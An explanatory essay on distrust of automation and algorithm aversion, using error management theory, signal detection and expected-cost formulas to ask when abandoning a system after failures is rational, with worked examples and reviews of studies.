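# Error management and distrust of automation: when overreacting to machine failures makes sense

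## Trust, reliance and the two mistakes a user of automation can make

People often stop using an automated system after seeing it fail, even when its record is better than that of any available alternative. Psychologists have mostly treated this as a bias, but error management theory, which comes from evolutionary psychology, gives a reason to reconsider. According to the theory, natural selection favours decision rules that lean towards the less harmful of two possible errors, even when this makes errors more frequent overall. If trusting a bad machine does more harm than distrusting a good one, a user who overreacts to failures may do better than one who weighs them evenly. Research on ecological rationality, which examines how well a simple decision rule fits the environment in which people use it, is also relevant. Few authors have connected either literature to research on automation,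 so anyone making this defence of distrust has to combine work from separate fields.

### Automation, trust and reliance

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the United States aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of the research up to the early 2000s, defines it as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Both definitions cover autopilots and programs that read X-rays.

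Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or mechanical, expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have a low opinion of a system and have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results for experiments that used objective metrics to measure whether people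 relied on AI advice appropriately, and found no consensus on what to measure among the 22 they kept.

Reliance is also a choice between the machine and a fallback, which may be the user's own judgement, another person, or doing nothing. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) describes the operator's decision as a choice between automation and a manual or less advanced means of control. Two of the causes it gives for bad decisions are that operators overlook one of the options or misjudge what the options are worth. A system that is right 90% of the time is worth relying on for someone who would be right 70% of the time without it, but not for a specialist who is right 97% of the time.

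### The four outcomes

Whether the system or the fallback would serve better is one question, and what the user does is another. Together they give four outcomes.

| | User relies on the system | User turns to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **System would serve better** | Sound reliance | Misplaced distrust |
| **Fallback would serve better** | Misplaced trust | Sound refusal |

The two wrong cells are named for attitudes but describe actions, so a user who relies on a poor system despite doubting it falls under misplaced trust. It also matters whether the comparison covers one decision or many. A model that forecasts better than its user over a year will do worse than her on some days, but that doesn't make relying on it a bad policy. Many experiments score single decisions, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of right advice as under-reliance, but whether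 a reaction to failure makes sense depends on results over the long run.

Lee and See give examples of both mistakes. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over before it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their potential benefit.

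In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named these mistakes misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. (They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard to the people who must work with it.) Misuse corresponds to misplaced trust and disuse to misplaced distrust, provided the automation is compared with the fallback rather than with perfection. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which signal something that is absent, and they blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 real faults and sounds wrongly in only one of every 100 healthy cases. If one case in a thousand contains a fault, a thousand cases will produce about ten false alarms and one true one. An operator who learns to ignore such an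 alarm is responding to a real excess of false alarms, but may still be wrong to ignore it.

### The finding behind "algorithm aversion"

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Psychologists had known for decades that simple statistical models tend to forecast better than people, by an average of 10 percent in a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Yet people often chose the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that experience was part of the reason, because all forecasters make errors and people would hold an error against a model more than against a person.

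In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers. They predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of the class, from application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The experimenters divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students beside the true results, another made its own predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each of the chosen estimates that fell within five percentiles of the true result.

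Four more studies varied the set-up and brought the total to 2,367 people. Two of them, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, replaced the students with American states, which participants ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Another had participants choose between the model and an earlier participant, instead of between the model and themselves. In the last, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and only the rule for paying participants varied.

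The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every condition. They made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model on the student task and 90 to 97 percent more on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw beforehand, people who had seen the model perform bet on it less often than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better, and they too bet on it less often than participants who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

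It is less obvious what these people got wrong. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15. The true figure was six, so watching had brought their beliefs closer to the truth. Their mistake was in choosing whether to bet on the model. Even among participants who rated the model as closer to perfect than themselves, 55 percent bet on it after seeing it err, compared with 63 percent of those who had not seen it. Participants in these studies were also reacting to a run of ten or fifteen forecasts, most of them off by some margin, rather than to a single breakdown.

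The payment rule treated a bad forecast the same way whether it came from the model or the participant. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own would have earned $1.38. Choosing their own forecasts brought no other benefit to make up for the 40-cent difference, so within the experiment it was still a mistake.

### How the finding has fared

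The phrase soon came to cover almost any preference for people over machines, but that broader claim has not held up well. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Two large meta-analyses have since examined the question. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion among consumers, of about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and approached zero in the most recent years.

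*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covered 442 results from 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they prefer the human, by a wider margin (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's summary of the work gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task for which people tend to favour AI. This makes it harder to generalise from the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which also tested forecasting. But an average over preferences of every kind tells us little about how people react just after a failure. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also tells us little about this. Its participants judged answers to economic questions no more harshly when the label named an AI chatbot instead of a human economist, but they had no history with the system to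 react to.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is divided. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested the 2015 explanation on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients and found, contrary to that explanation, that they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in themselves. Because these patients live with their algorithm and its results, their behavior is a better guide to long-term use than behavior in a 20-minute session. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Algorithm Aversion* that drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform often ignored the system's advice on where to wait for passengers, especially when it conflicted with their own experience at that place and hour.

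Misplaced distrust and misplaced trust both persist. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 45 percent of participants from the American public and 44 percent of those from the military academy at West Point failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm. The experiment could not rule out that some of them were simply sure of their first answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when they believed it came from an AI.

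### Steep reactions and double standards

Discussions of algorithm aversion often conflate two largely unrelated patterns. The first is that trust drops more after a failure than it rises after a success. Suppose a user's trust in a system stands at 80 on a 100-point scale, and each failure subtracts 20 points while each success adds 2. It then takes ten successes in a row to make up for one failure. This pattern is not specific to machines, and the same user might respond to a new colleague in the same way.

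The other pattern is a double standard: people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a test in which either an admissions officer or an admissions algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. When human officers were the customary method, participants rated the error at 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6 if the algorithm made it and 4.23 if the officer did. When the researchers described the algorithm as the customary method, the gap shrank to 4.91 against 4.60, so a good part of the double standard looks like suspicion of whatever is new. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports, from four experiments, that people generalise more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one.

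Lin's insulin data contradict the double standard that Dietvorst and colleagues used to explain their result. Neither study measured how much trust a single success restores. Error management theory's defence concerns how far one failure should move a user from a system to a fallback, and it would apply equally if the system were a person. A double standard would need its own justification. Why people react as they do, whether from inflated expectations or something else, is a separate question, because a habit can be useful whatever its origin.

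Someone who gives up on a system after one failure will sometimes give up on a good one. If the failure was bad luck, the user is left with an inferior fallback and no chance to find out. Such a user may well make more wrong choices than one who weighs failures and successes evenly. But outside an experiment that pays the same dollar for every correct answer, some wrong choices can do more harm than others. An unnecessary return to manual control may waste an hour, while an autopilot that nobody overrules may destroy an aircraft. A steep reaction to failure might therefore be good policy even when it produces more mistakes.

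## Error management theory: why unequal costs favour a one-sided decision rule

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) uses a winnower, a machine that separates wheat from chaff with a blower, to show why making more mistakes can be worthwhile. If the blower runs too fast, wheat flies off with the chaff, and if it runs too slowly, chaff stays in with the wheat. A farmer who minds losing wheat more than finding chaff will turn the speed down, even if a higher speed would sort more of the material correctly. Error management theory applies the same reasoning to minds, with natural selection in place of the farmer.

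### Where the theory came from

The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book on perception. Someone listening for a faint tone in a noisy room will sometimes hear a tone that isn't there and sometimes miss one that is. Waiting for a clearer sound reduces false alarms but increases misses. Unless the evidence improves, this trade-off is unavoidable, and the best threshold depends on how harmful each error is. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, note that people design things this way. Scientists usually consider a false discovery worse than an overlooked one, so their statistical tests demand strong evidence. Fire alarms are designed to go off on weaker evidence because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm.

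Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, used the fire alarm as a model for the body's defences. Coughing, vomiting and anxiety do little harm compared with the infection, poison or attack they protect against, so a well-regulated body will often produce them when nothing is wrong. He called this the smoke detector principle. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he says it helps explain why doctors can often safely suppress a cough or a fever, and why doing so occasionally causes harm, as when a patient who cannot cough after surgery develops pneumonia.

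Haselton and Buss extended the argument to human judgement, for cases in which one error was consistently more harmful to our ancestors than the other. Six years later, Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, gave the theory its mathematical form and applied it to many known biases. The basic idea had occurred to many people before, few of whom cited one another. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error* (2013), trace it back to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because wrongly believing does much less harm than wrongly not believing. They also cite the "life–dinner principle" from the study of animal behaviour, that missing a meal harms an animal less than being eaten, and an argument from international relations that a state is safer overestimating its rivals' aggression than underestimating it.

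### Deriving the rule

Suppose an animal notices a long, thin shape in the grass and must either jump away or stay. There are four possible outcomes. Jumping from a snake is a hit and staying beside one is a miss. Jumping from a stick is a false alarm and staying beside one is a correct rejection. Write V for the value of an outcome to the animal, P for probability, and a vertical bar for "given". Over many encounters, the expected value of any rule for deciding when to jump is

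P(snake) × [P(jump | snake) × V(hit) + P(stay | snake) × V(miss)] + P(stick) × [P(stay | stick) × V(rejection) + P(jump | stick) × V(false alarm)]

Haselton and Nettle refer readers to Green and Swets for the proof of which rule makes this sum largest, but it takes only a few lines. The animal has some evidence, *e*, such as a movement or a pattern of scales. Given that evidence, jumping is the better choice when

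P(snake | *e*) × V(hit) + P(stick | *e*) × V(false alarm) > P(snake | *e*) × V(miss) + P(stick | *e*) × V(rejection)

Now define the cost of each error as the difference between its value and the value of the right choice in the same situation. The cost of a miss, C(miss), is V(hit) − V(miss), and the cost of a false alarm, C(false alarm), is V(rejection) − V(false alarm). Collecting terms gives

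P(snake | *e*) × C(miss) > P(stick | *e*) × C(false alarm)

Bayes' theorem splits the odds of a snake into two parts, the odds before the animal saw anything and the strength of the evidence. Substituting these and rearranging gives the rule to jump when

P(*e* | snake) / P(*e* | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this evidence is if the object is a snake than if it is a stick. The right-hand side is the threshold the ratio has to exceed, which falls as snakes become more common and as the cost of a miss rises. The benefits of correct choices also affect the threshold, because the definition of each cost includes them.

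Haselton and Nettle equate acting as if a snake were there with believing it is there, but the threshold for action is the same whether or not the animal judges the odds accurately. The rule matters only when the evidence is ambiguous. If snakes and sticks never looked alike, the animal could avoid both errors. Nesse points out that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety.

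Biologists still use this framework. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), which models animals that listen to other species' alarm calls, starts from the same four outcomes. Fleeing uses energy, and staying when no predator is near lets the animal keep feeding. The model also includes the effect of the animal's energy running down. A false alarm that is trivial for a well-fed animal may be serious for a starving one, so the best threshold can change from hour to hour even if the predators stay the same.

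### Snakes and sticks

Haselton and Nettle's example assumes, for convenience, that 10 percent of the shapes are snakes and 90 percent are sticks, and that a false alarm costs one unit of wasted energy. The animal should then jump when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9 divided by the cost of a miss, which is 9/10 if a miss costs 10 and 9/50 if it costs 50. Haselton and Nettle print the first threshold as 0.82, but their formula gives 0.9. They may have divided by 11 by mistake, since 9/11 is about 0.82. Both figures are below one, and their argument does not depend on which is correct.

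A threshold of 9/50 is very low. The animal should jump even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce the evidence. Sticks are also nine times as common as snakes, so the odds against a snake are 50 to 1. Haselton and Nettle describe the stick as over five times more likely in this case, but that figure reflects only the evidence and leaves out how common sticks are.

Suppose two animals each come across 100 snakes and 900 sticks, and failing to jump at a snake does 50 units of harm, while jumping at a stick does one. The calmer animal jumps at 60 of the snakes and nine of the sticks, so it makes 49 mistakes, which do 2,009 units of harm. The more nervous one jumps at 98 of the snakes and 360 of the sticks. It makes 362 mistakes, more than seven times as many, but they do only 460 units of harm. Scoring the animals on accuracy would therefore favour the calmer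 one, even though it is much more likely to die.

Haselton and Nettle call a threshold of one unbiased, but McKay and Efferson object that this is true only if snakes and sticks are equally common. If sticks outnumber snakes nine to one and the two errors are equally bad, a threshold of nine produces the fewest mistakes. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the threshold drops below nine, so the rule is already biased towards seeing snakes well before the threshold falls below one.

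### How small a difference is enough

It is often easier to ask how probable the danger must be, once the animal has taken everything into account, before it should act. Call that probability *p*, and let *z* be the cost of the more expensive error divided by the cost of the cheaper one. For the snake, *z* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Jumping is the better choice when *p* × *z* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that

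*p* > 1 / (1 + *z*)

McKay and Efferson call this the minimum necessary belief. Their formula is more complicated because it allows for people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. It reduces to this one when people always choose the better option. The two ways of stating the rule compare as follows for the snake.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Likelihood ratio needed when 10% of shapes are snakes | Minimum belief that it is a snake |
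|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2% |

Nesse's example of a lion follows the same formula. An animal uses 100 calories when it runs from a noise and loses 10,000 when it fails to run from a lion, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1 percent. Since running uses 100 calories even when there is a lion, a miss is worse than a hit by 9,900 calories. That makes *z* 99, and 1/(1 + 99) is again 1 percent. Nesse concludes that 99 percent of the animal's flights will be false alarms, but this holds only for noises right at the threshold. The animal will also run from louder and more distinctive noises, and a larger share of those will come from lions.

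Most of the drop in the minimum belief happens while the cost ratio *z* is still small. Raising *z* from 1 to 2 lowers the minimum belief by about 17 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 51 lowers it by about 0.04. The slope of the curve is −1/(1 + *z*)², which is −1/4 when the costs are equal and −1/100 when *z* is 9. When *z* is 4, the minimum belief is 20 percent, so further increases can lower it by at most another 20 points.

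A decision rule can therefore lean strongly to one side even when neither error is catastrophic. If missing a danger does three times as much harm as a false alarm, a one-in-four chance of danger is enough to justify acting. Anyone applying the rule needs to know whether the two errors are about equally harmful or one is three times worse. Whether one is 50 or 100 times worse makes little difference, unless the probability of danger is between 1 and 2 percent.

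### Caution and boldness

Food aversion is the example of caution in Haselton and Nettle that most resembles giving up on a machine after a single failure. One bout of sickness can put an animal off a food for a very long time, even if it fell ill hours after the meal. Many of these foods are harmless, and the animal may lose a source of nutrition for life. But poison can kill it, and it usually has something else to eat. Vampire bats, which live only on blood drunk fresh from a living host, cannot form such aversions. Avoiding blood would protect them from little and leave them with nothing to eat.

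The same rule favours trying when missing an opportunity is the more costly error. If a failed attempt costs 1 and missing a real chance of success costs 9, trying is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. Haselton and Nettle use this to explain why people overestimate their ability to influence events. In a typical experiment on this illusion of control, participants press a key that has no effect on what happens. Pressing it costs almost nothing, and giving up would be a more costly mistake if the key did work. Haselton and Nettle expect most people to be both too fearful of outside threats and too hopeful about their own efforts. Johnson and colleagues summarise the two tendencies with the proverbs "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained", and place them at opposite ends of one curve.

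Haselton and Buss's main new prediction was that women would err towards distrust by underestimating how committed men are to a relationship. They argued that an ancestral woman who wrongly believed a man would stay might have had to raise a child alone, whereas one who wrongly doubted him would probably have lost only time while he kept trying to convince her. Haselton and Nettle later illustrated this with an example in which 60 percent of men would stay, wrongly doubting a man costs 5, and wrongly believing him costs 30. A woman should then believe a man only if the evidence of his commitment is at least (40/60) × (30/5) = 4 times as probable from a man who would stay as from one who would leave. Combined with the 60 percent base rate, this means being about 86 percent sure that he would stay.

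To test the prediction, Haselton and Buss asked 113 male and 104 female undergraduates how far they agreed with three statements about men avoiding commitment, such as that men tend to be afraid of marriage. Women agreed more, averaging 4.52 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.96 for men. The two sexes did not differ significantly when they rated similar statements about women. These results don't show that the women were wrong about men, since men may be too kind to their own sex. All three statements were also worded negatively. Haselton and Buss ran a second study with 289 participants to address this leading wording and add self-ratings, and it produced the same bias.

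### Trust between people

People also judge character cautiously after a single bad act. In an experiment by Reeder and Spores that Haselton and Nettle describe, participants judged a man who stole from a charitable fund to be immoral, whether or not his date had encouraged him to steal. When he donated money instead, they gave him less credit if she had encouraged it. Haselton and Nettle explain this difference by arguing that avoiding a decent person is usually a smaller loss than being hurt or exploited by a bad one.

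However, people are often more generous to strangers than is in their immediate interest. The standard test is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. Since the players will never meet again and know nothing of each other's reputation, economic theory predicts that neither will cooperate, but many people do.

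The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues attribute this cooperation to what they call the social exchange heuristic. A player can err by cooperating when cheating would have had no consequences, or by cheating when it does have them. Needless cooperation typically costs a few dollars, while cheating outside the laboratory can lead to exclusion from a group. If exclusion is 50 times as harmful as needless cooperation, cooperating is the better choice whenever the chance of consequences is above 2 percent. Haselton and Nettle add that our ancestors would have met the same people repeatedly, so a mind adapted to those conditions might expect consequences even when an experimenter has ruled them out.

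Yamagishi's account implies that people cooperate more where exclusion does them more harm. He and his colleagues did find that Japanese participants, whose exchange networks are often closed to outsiders, cooperated more in one-shot games than Americans did. Other researchers explain cooperation in these games differently, and Haselton and Nettle leave open whether their explanations are alternatives to Yamagishi's or complement it.

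People also gave strangers the benefit of the doubt in a recent experiment on written messages. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) had 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application, and rate Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. They told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that an AI chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. On a standardised scale, Alex's average rating was 0.39 in the first group and −0.94 in the second. Readers who were told nothing gave 0.43, about the same as those who knew Alex was the author. Those who were told it could be either gave 0.13, still far closer to the human score than to the chatbot score.

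If readers in the uncertain group weighted the two known cases by how likely each was, they rated the message as though there were a 19.4 percent chance that AI wrote it. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46 percent of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But a person who used AI for one message may have written dozens without it, and some had used it only for editing. The share of messages written entirely by AI could easily have been below 19 percent, in which case the readers were not too trusting.

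Zhu and Molnar suggest that readers may fear making a false accusation more than being naive. They present this as an alternative to calculating expected value, although Haselton and Nettle derive their rule from that calculation. Zhu and Molnar also suggest that readers had too little experience with AI or preferred to think well of others, but their experiment tested none of these three explanations. Nobody measured how much a false accusation would harm a reader. If readers had been suspicious instead, one could have explained the result just as easily by saying that being fooled is worse than being rude.

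### Could the theory be wrong?

The most serious objection to the theory is that it seems flexible enough to explain anything. It can explain caution by saying that missed dangers cost more, and boldness by saying that missed opportunities do. Some of its supporters' claims invite this criticism. Johnson and colleagues, for example, argue that the costs of two errors were almost never exactly equal over evolutionary history, and that "most if not all psychological biases" therefore fit the theory.

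For example, Haselton and Nettle's explanation of people's optimism about their health may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the result. People tend to underestimate their chances of falling ill, and Haselton and Nettle admit that this looks like the opposite of what a smoke detector would do. They reinterpret the finding as optimism about how well people's own precautions will work, arguing that needless precautions do less harm than neglecting useful ones.

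Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that humans may have inherited biases in perception, such as hearing approaching sounds as closer than they are, and in emotions such as disgust. But he calls the claim that biases in belief and doubt are inherited a "just-so" story that no evidence could refute, since its defenders could always hope to find another example. Fox is promoting a rival theory, in which people learn from experience and from others how much evidence to demand. His best evidence is that studies have found no commitment scepticism among women past the menopause, or among women with a strong interest in a committed relationship.

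These exceptions are what one would expect if the tendency depends on which error does more harm, and they count against a fixed instinct. A woman who can no longer become pregnant doesn't risk having to raise a child alone, and a woman who wants a lasting relationship loses more by turning away a man who would have stayed. Fox disagrees with Haselton and Buss about how people come to have the tendency, but agrees that its direction depends on which error does more harm.

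The theory becomes testable when researchers first establish the costs from something other than the behaviour they want to explain. The formula then predicts the direction of the bias, and evidence can contradict that prediction. Haselton and Buss did part of this with what they called the sister correction. They had argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed opportunity was more costly to ancestral men than a failed advance. A sister is not a potential mate, so they predicted that men would read their sisters' intentions accurately. Their second study reports a condition in which the men's bias disappeared, as predicted. If men had a general tendency to see sexual interest everywhere, the bias should have remained.

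Still, Haselton and Buss reasoned about the costs instead of measuring them. Haselton and Nettle cite one measurement, from traditional societies, where the lack of a father's support can more than double a child's risk of dying, but they give no figure for the other cost, what a woman loses by waiting. We can't infer the costs from behaviour alone. McKay and Efferson show that someone may lean strongly towards one error because they think a difference in costs is likely, that it is large, or that the dangerous state is probable. Countless combinations of these beliefs would produce the same choices.

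The theory makes two claims, and the objection applies only to the first. The first claim is that selection gave people a particular bias. This is a historical claim, and no one can go back to measure the harm that errors did to our ancestors. The second is that a decision-maker should lean towards the less harmful error. As McKay and Efferson point out, this follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Only the second claim matters to someone deciding whether to keep using a machine, and the relevant losses are today's, which people can often count in hours, money or injuries. An inherited bias would not settle that decision anyway. Johnson and colleagues warn that a bias that suited past conditions can do damage in present ones. For example, the caution that protects an animal from poisonous berries may be unnecessary with a spelling checker.

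## How to compare the costs of trusting and distrusting a system

A fair comparison of trusting and distrusting a system has to include the errors and effort on both sides. An animal that jumps away from a shape in the grass is safe whether the shape was a snake or a stick, but someone who rejects a machine's advice can still make a mistake. A radiologist who overrules a program may misread the scan herself, and working without the program may take her longer.

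### The reliance threshold

Let p be the system's reliability, the share of cases it gets right, and let h be the accuracy of the fallback. An error by the system costs C_A on average and an error by the fallback costs C_H, both measured against the right outcome. The fallback may also take extra effort, k, such as the time needed to do a calculation by hand. Relying on the system is the better choice when its expected cost per case is lower:

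(1 − p) × C_A < (1 − h) × C_H + k

Rearranging gives the reliance threshold, the lowest reliability at which relying is worthwhile:

p* = 1 − [(1 − h) × C_H + k] / C_A

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It requires the probability of a failure, the costs, and separate rates of misses and false alarms for the person and the machine. The formula above combines these into two averages, the cost of the system's average error and the cost of the person's. These can differ even if a miss costs the same whoever makes it. Suppose a miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1. If 80 of the system's 100 errors are misses, its average error costs 2.6. If only 20 of the person's 100 errors are misses, the person's average error costs 1.4.

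When the two averages are equal, the threshold is h − k/C, where C is the cost of any error. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives this version and points out that a rational person may follow a system less accurate than she is, because overruling it takes effort. The paper calls this overreliance, but it is a sensible trade for a user who bears both the effort and the errors. In the paper's experiment, 180 people classified distorted images with an AI's help. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance when it was offered only where the AI was unsure, while a bonus available on every image encouraged people to game the scheme.

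### Three cases

Suppose the fallback is right 90 percent of the time and takes 0.5 units of extra effort. If every error costs 10 units, the fallback costs an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 = 1.5 units per case, so trusting the system costs less only if it is right more than 1 − 1.5/10, or 85 percent, of the time. If a system error costs 100 units while a fallback error still costs 10, this threshold rises to 1 − 1.5/100, or 98.5 percent. If both kinds of error cost 100 units, the fallback costs 10.5 units per case and the threshold is 89.5 percent.

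High stakes alone do not justify special distrust. Making every error ten times as harmful raises the threshold only from 85 to 89.5 percent. It rises because the saved effort now matters less. However high the stakes, the threshold never passes the fallback's 90 percent unless the system's errors do more harm than the fallback's. Someone who considers a decision too important to leave to a machine therefore needs a reason to think that the machine's mistakes would be worse than her own.

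Because the threshold depends on how much errors cost, no single level of reliability suits every task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 percent. That is a useful warning about typical experiments, but with the same fallback, a system that is right 75 percent of the time isn't reliable enough if each error costs 10 units. If each error costs 1 unit, the threshold is 40 percent and the system is well worth using.

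A user rarely knows a system's reliability exactly. Suppose she thinks it is either a good system, right 99.5 percent of the time, or a bad one, right 80 percent of the time. The cost of misplaced trust is what she loses by relying on the bad system instead of the fallback, and the cost of misplaced distrust is what she loses by giving up the good one. Error management theory implies that she should stop relying on the system once the probability that it is bad exceeds the cost of misplaced distrust divided by the sum of the two costs.

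| Cost of a system error / fallback error | Reliance threshold | Cost of misplaced trust | Cost of misplaced distrust | Stop relying if the chance of a bad system exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 85% | 0.5 | 1.45 | 74% |
| 100 / 10 | 98.5% | 18.5 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 / 100 | 89.5% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |

If a failure raises her estimate of the chance that the system is bad from 2 to 10 percent, she should quit in the second case, but 10 percent is far too low to justify quitting in the other two. In the first case, quitting a good system is worse than continuing to use a bad one, so she should keep using the system even when she thinks it is probably bad.

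A person can apply the rule badly by misjudging the probabilities or the costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates the same two mistakes in AI models, which get even simple two-option decisions wrong when the costs are stated.

### What makes a system's errors cost more

A user who notices an error in time may lose only the minute it takes to discard the output. A garbled sentence is harmless if someone reads it before sending, but a plausible wrong dose may reach the patient. Yet the errors that are easy to catch can damage trust more. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which failures on easy tasks reduced trust and reliance more than failures on difficult ones, because failures on easy tasks were easier to notice. A user who drops a system after an obvious blunder may therefore be reacting to one of its least harmful errors. She has better reason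 to drop it if the blunder suggests that the system is also making errors she can't see.

It also matters whether someone can undo the error. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step computer tasks such as booking a trip. These tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it and force the user to start again. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 30 right is about 55 percent. A wrong click wastes a few seconds if the user finds it at once, but the whole run if she finds it at the end. If the task ends in a payment or a deleted file, running it again may not repair the damage.

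Scale is a less straightforward reason for distrust. A program may repeat one mistake in every similar case, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. But p already includes each repetition, so if the harms add up, a thousand small errors of the same kind do no more harm than a thousand of different kinds. Repetition raises C_A when the total harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a lender can absorb ten bad loans but may go bankrupt after a thousand. Repetition can also reduce the harm, since one repair may remove the mistake everywhere.

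The threshold depends as much on the quality of the fallback as on any property of the system. If the fallback takes no extra effort, the system is worth relying on unless its errors cost more than (1 − h)/(1 − p) times as much as the fallback's, where h is the fallback's accuracy and p is the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on ten sets of decisions. At telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so the AI is worth relying on unless its errors cost more than 0.49/0.13, or almost four, times as much as a person's. At judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so the AI's errors would have to cost at least a quarter less than a person's.

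### Accepting advice without being able to judge it

So far the user has had to choose either the system or the fallback for a whole run of cases. In practice she often forms her own opinion, sees the AI's, and decides case by case which to follow. Berger and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem, with correct advice as the signal. Following correct advice is a hit, and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. Their model has separate measures for how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice and how readily she accepts advice of any quality.

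If she can't tell good advice from bad at all, and follows a share s of the advice that contradicts her, their formula reduces to

accuracy = h + s × (p − h)

When a user cannot tell which pieces of advice are wrong, accepting more advice helps on average if the AI is more accurate than she is, and hurts if it is less accurate. With the hotel reviews, her accuracy would rise from 51 percent if she ignored the AI to 87 percent if she always followed it, so she may do well to accept advice liberally. With the book reviews, the same policy would lower her accuracy.

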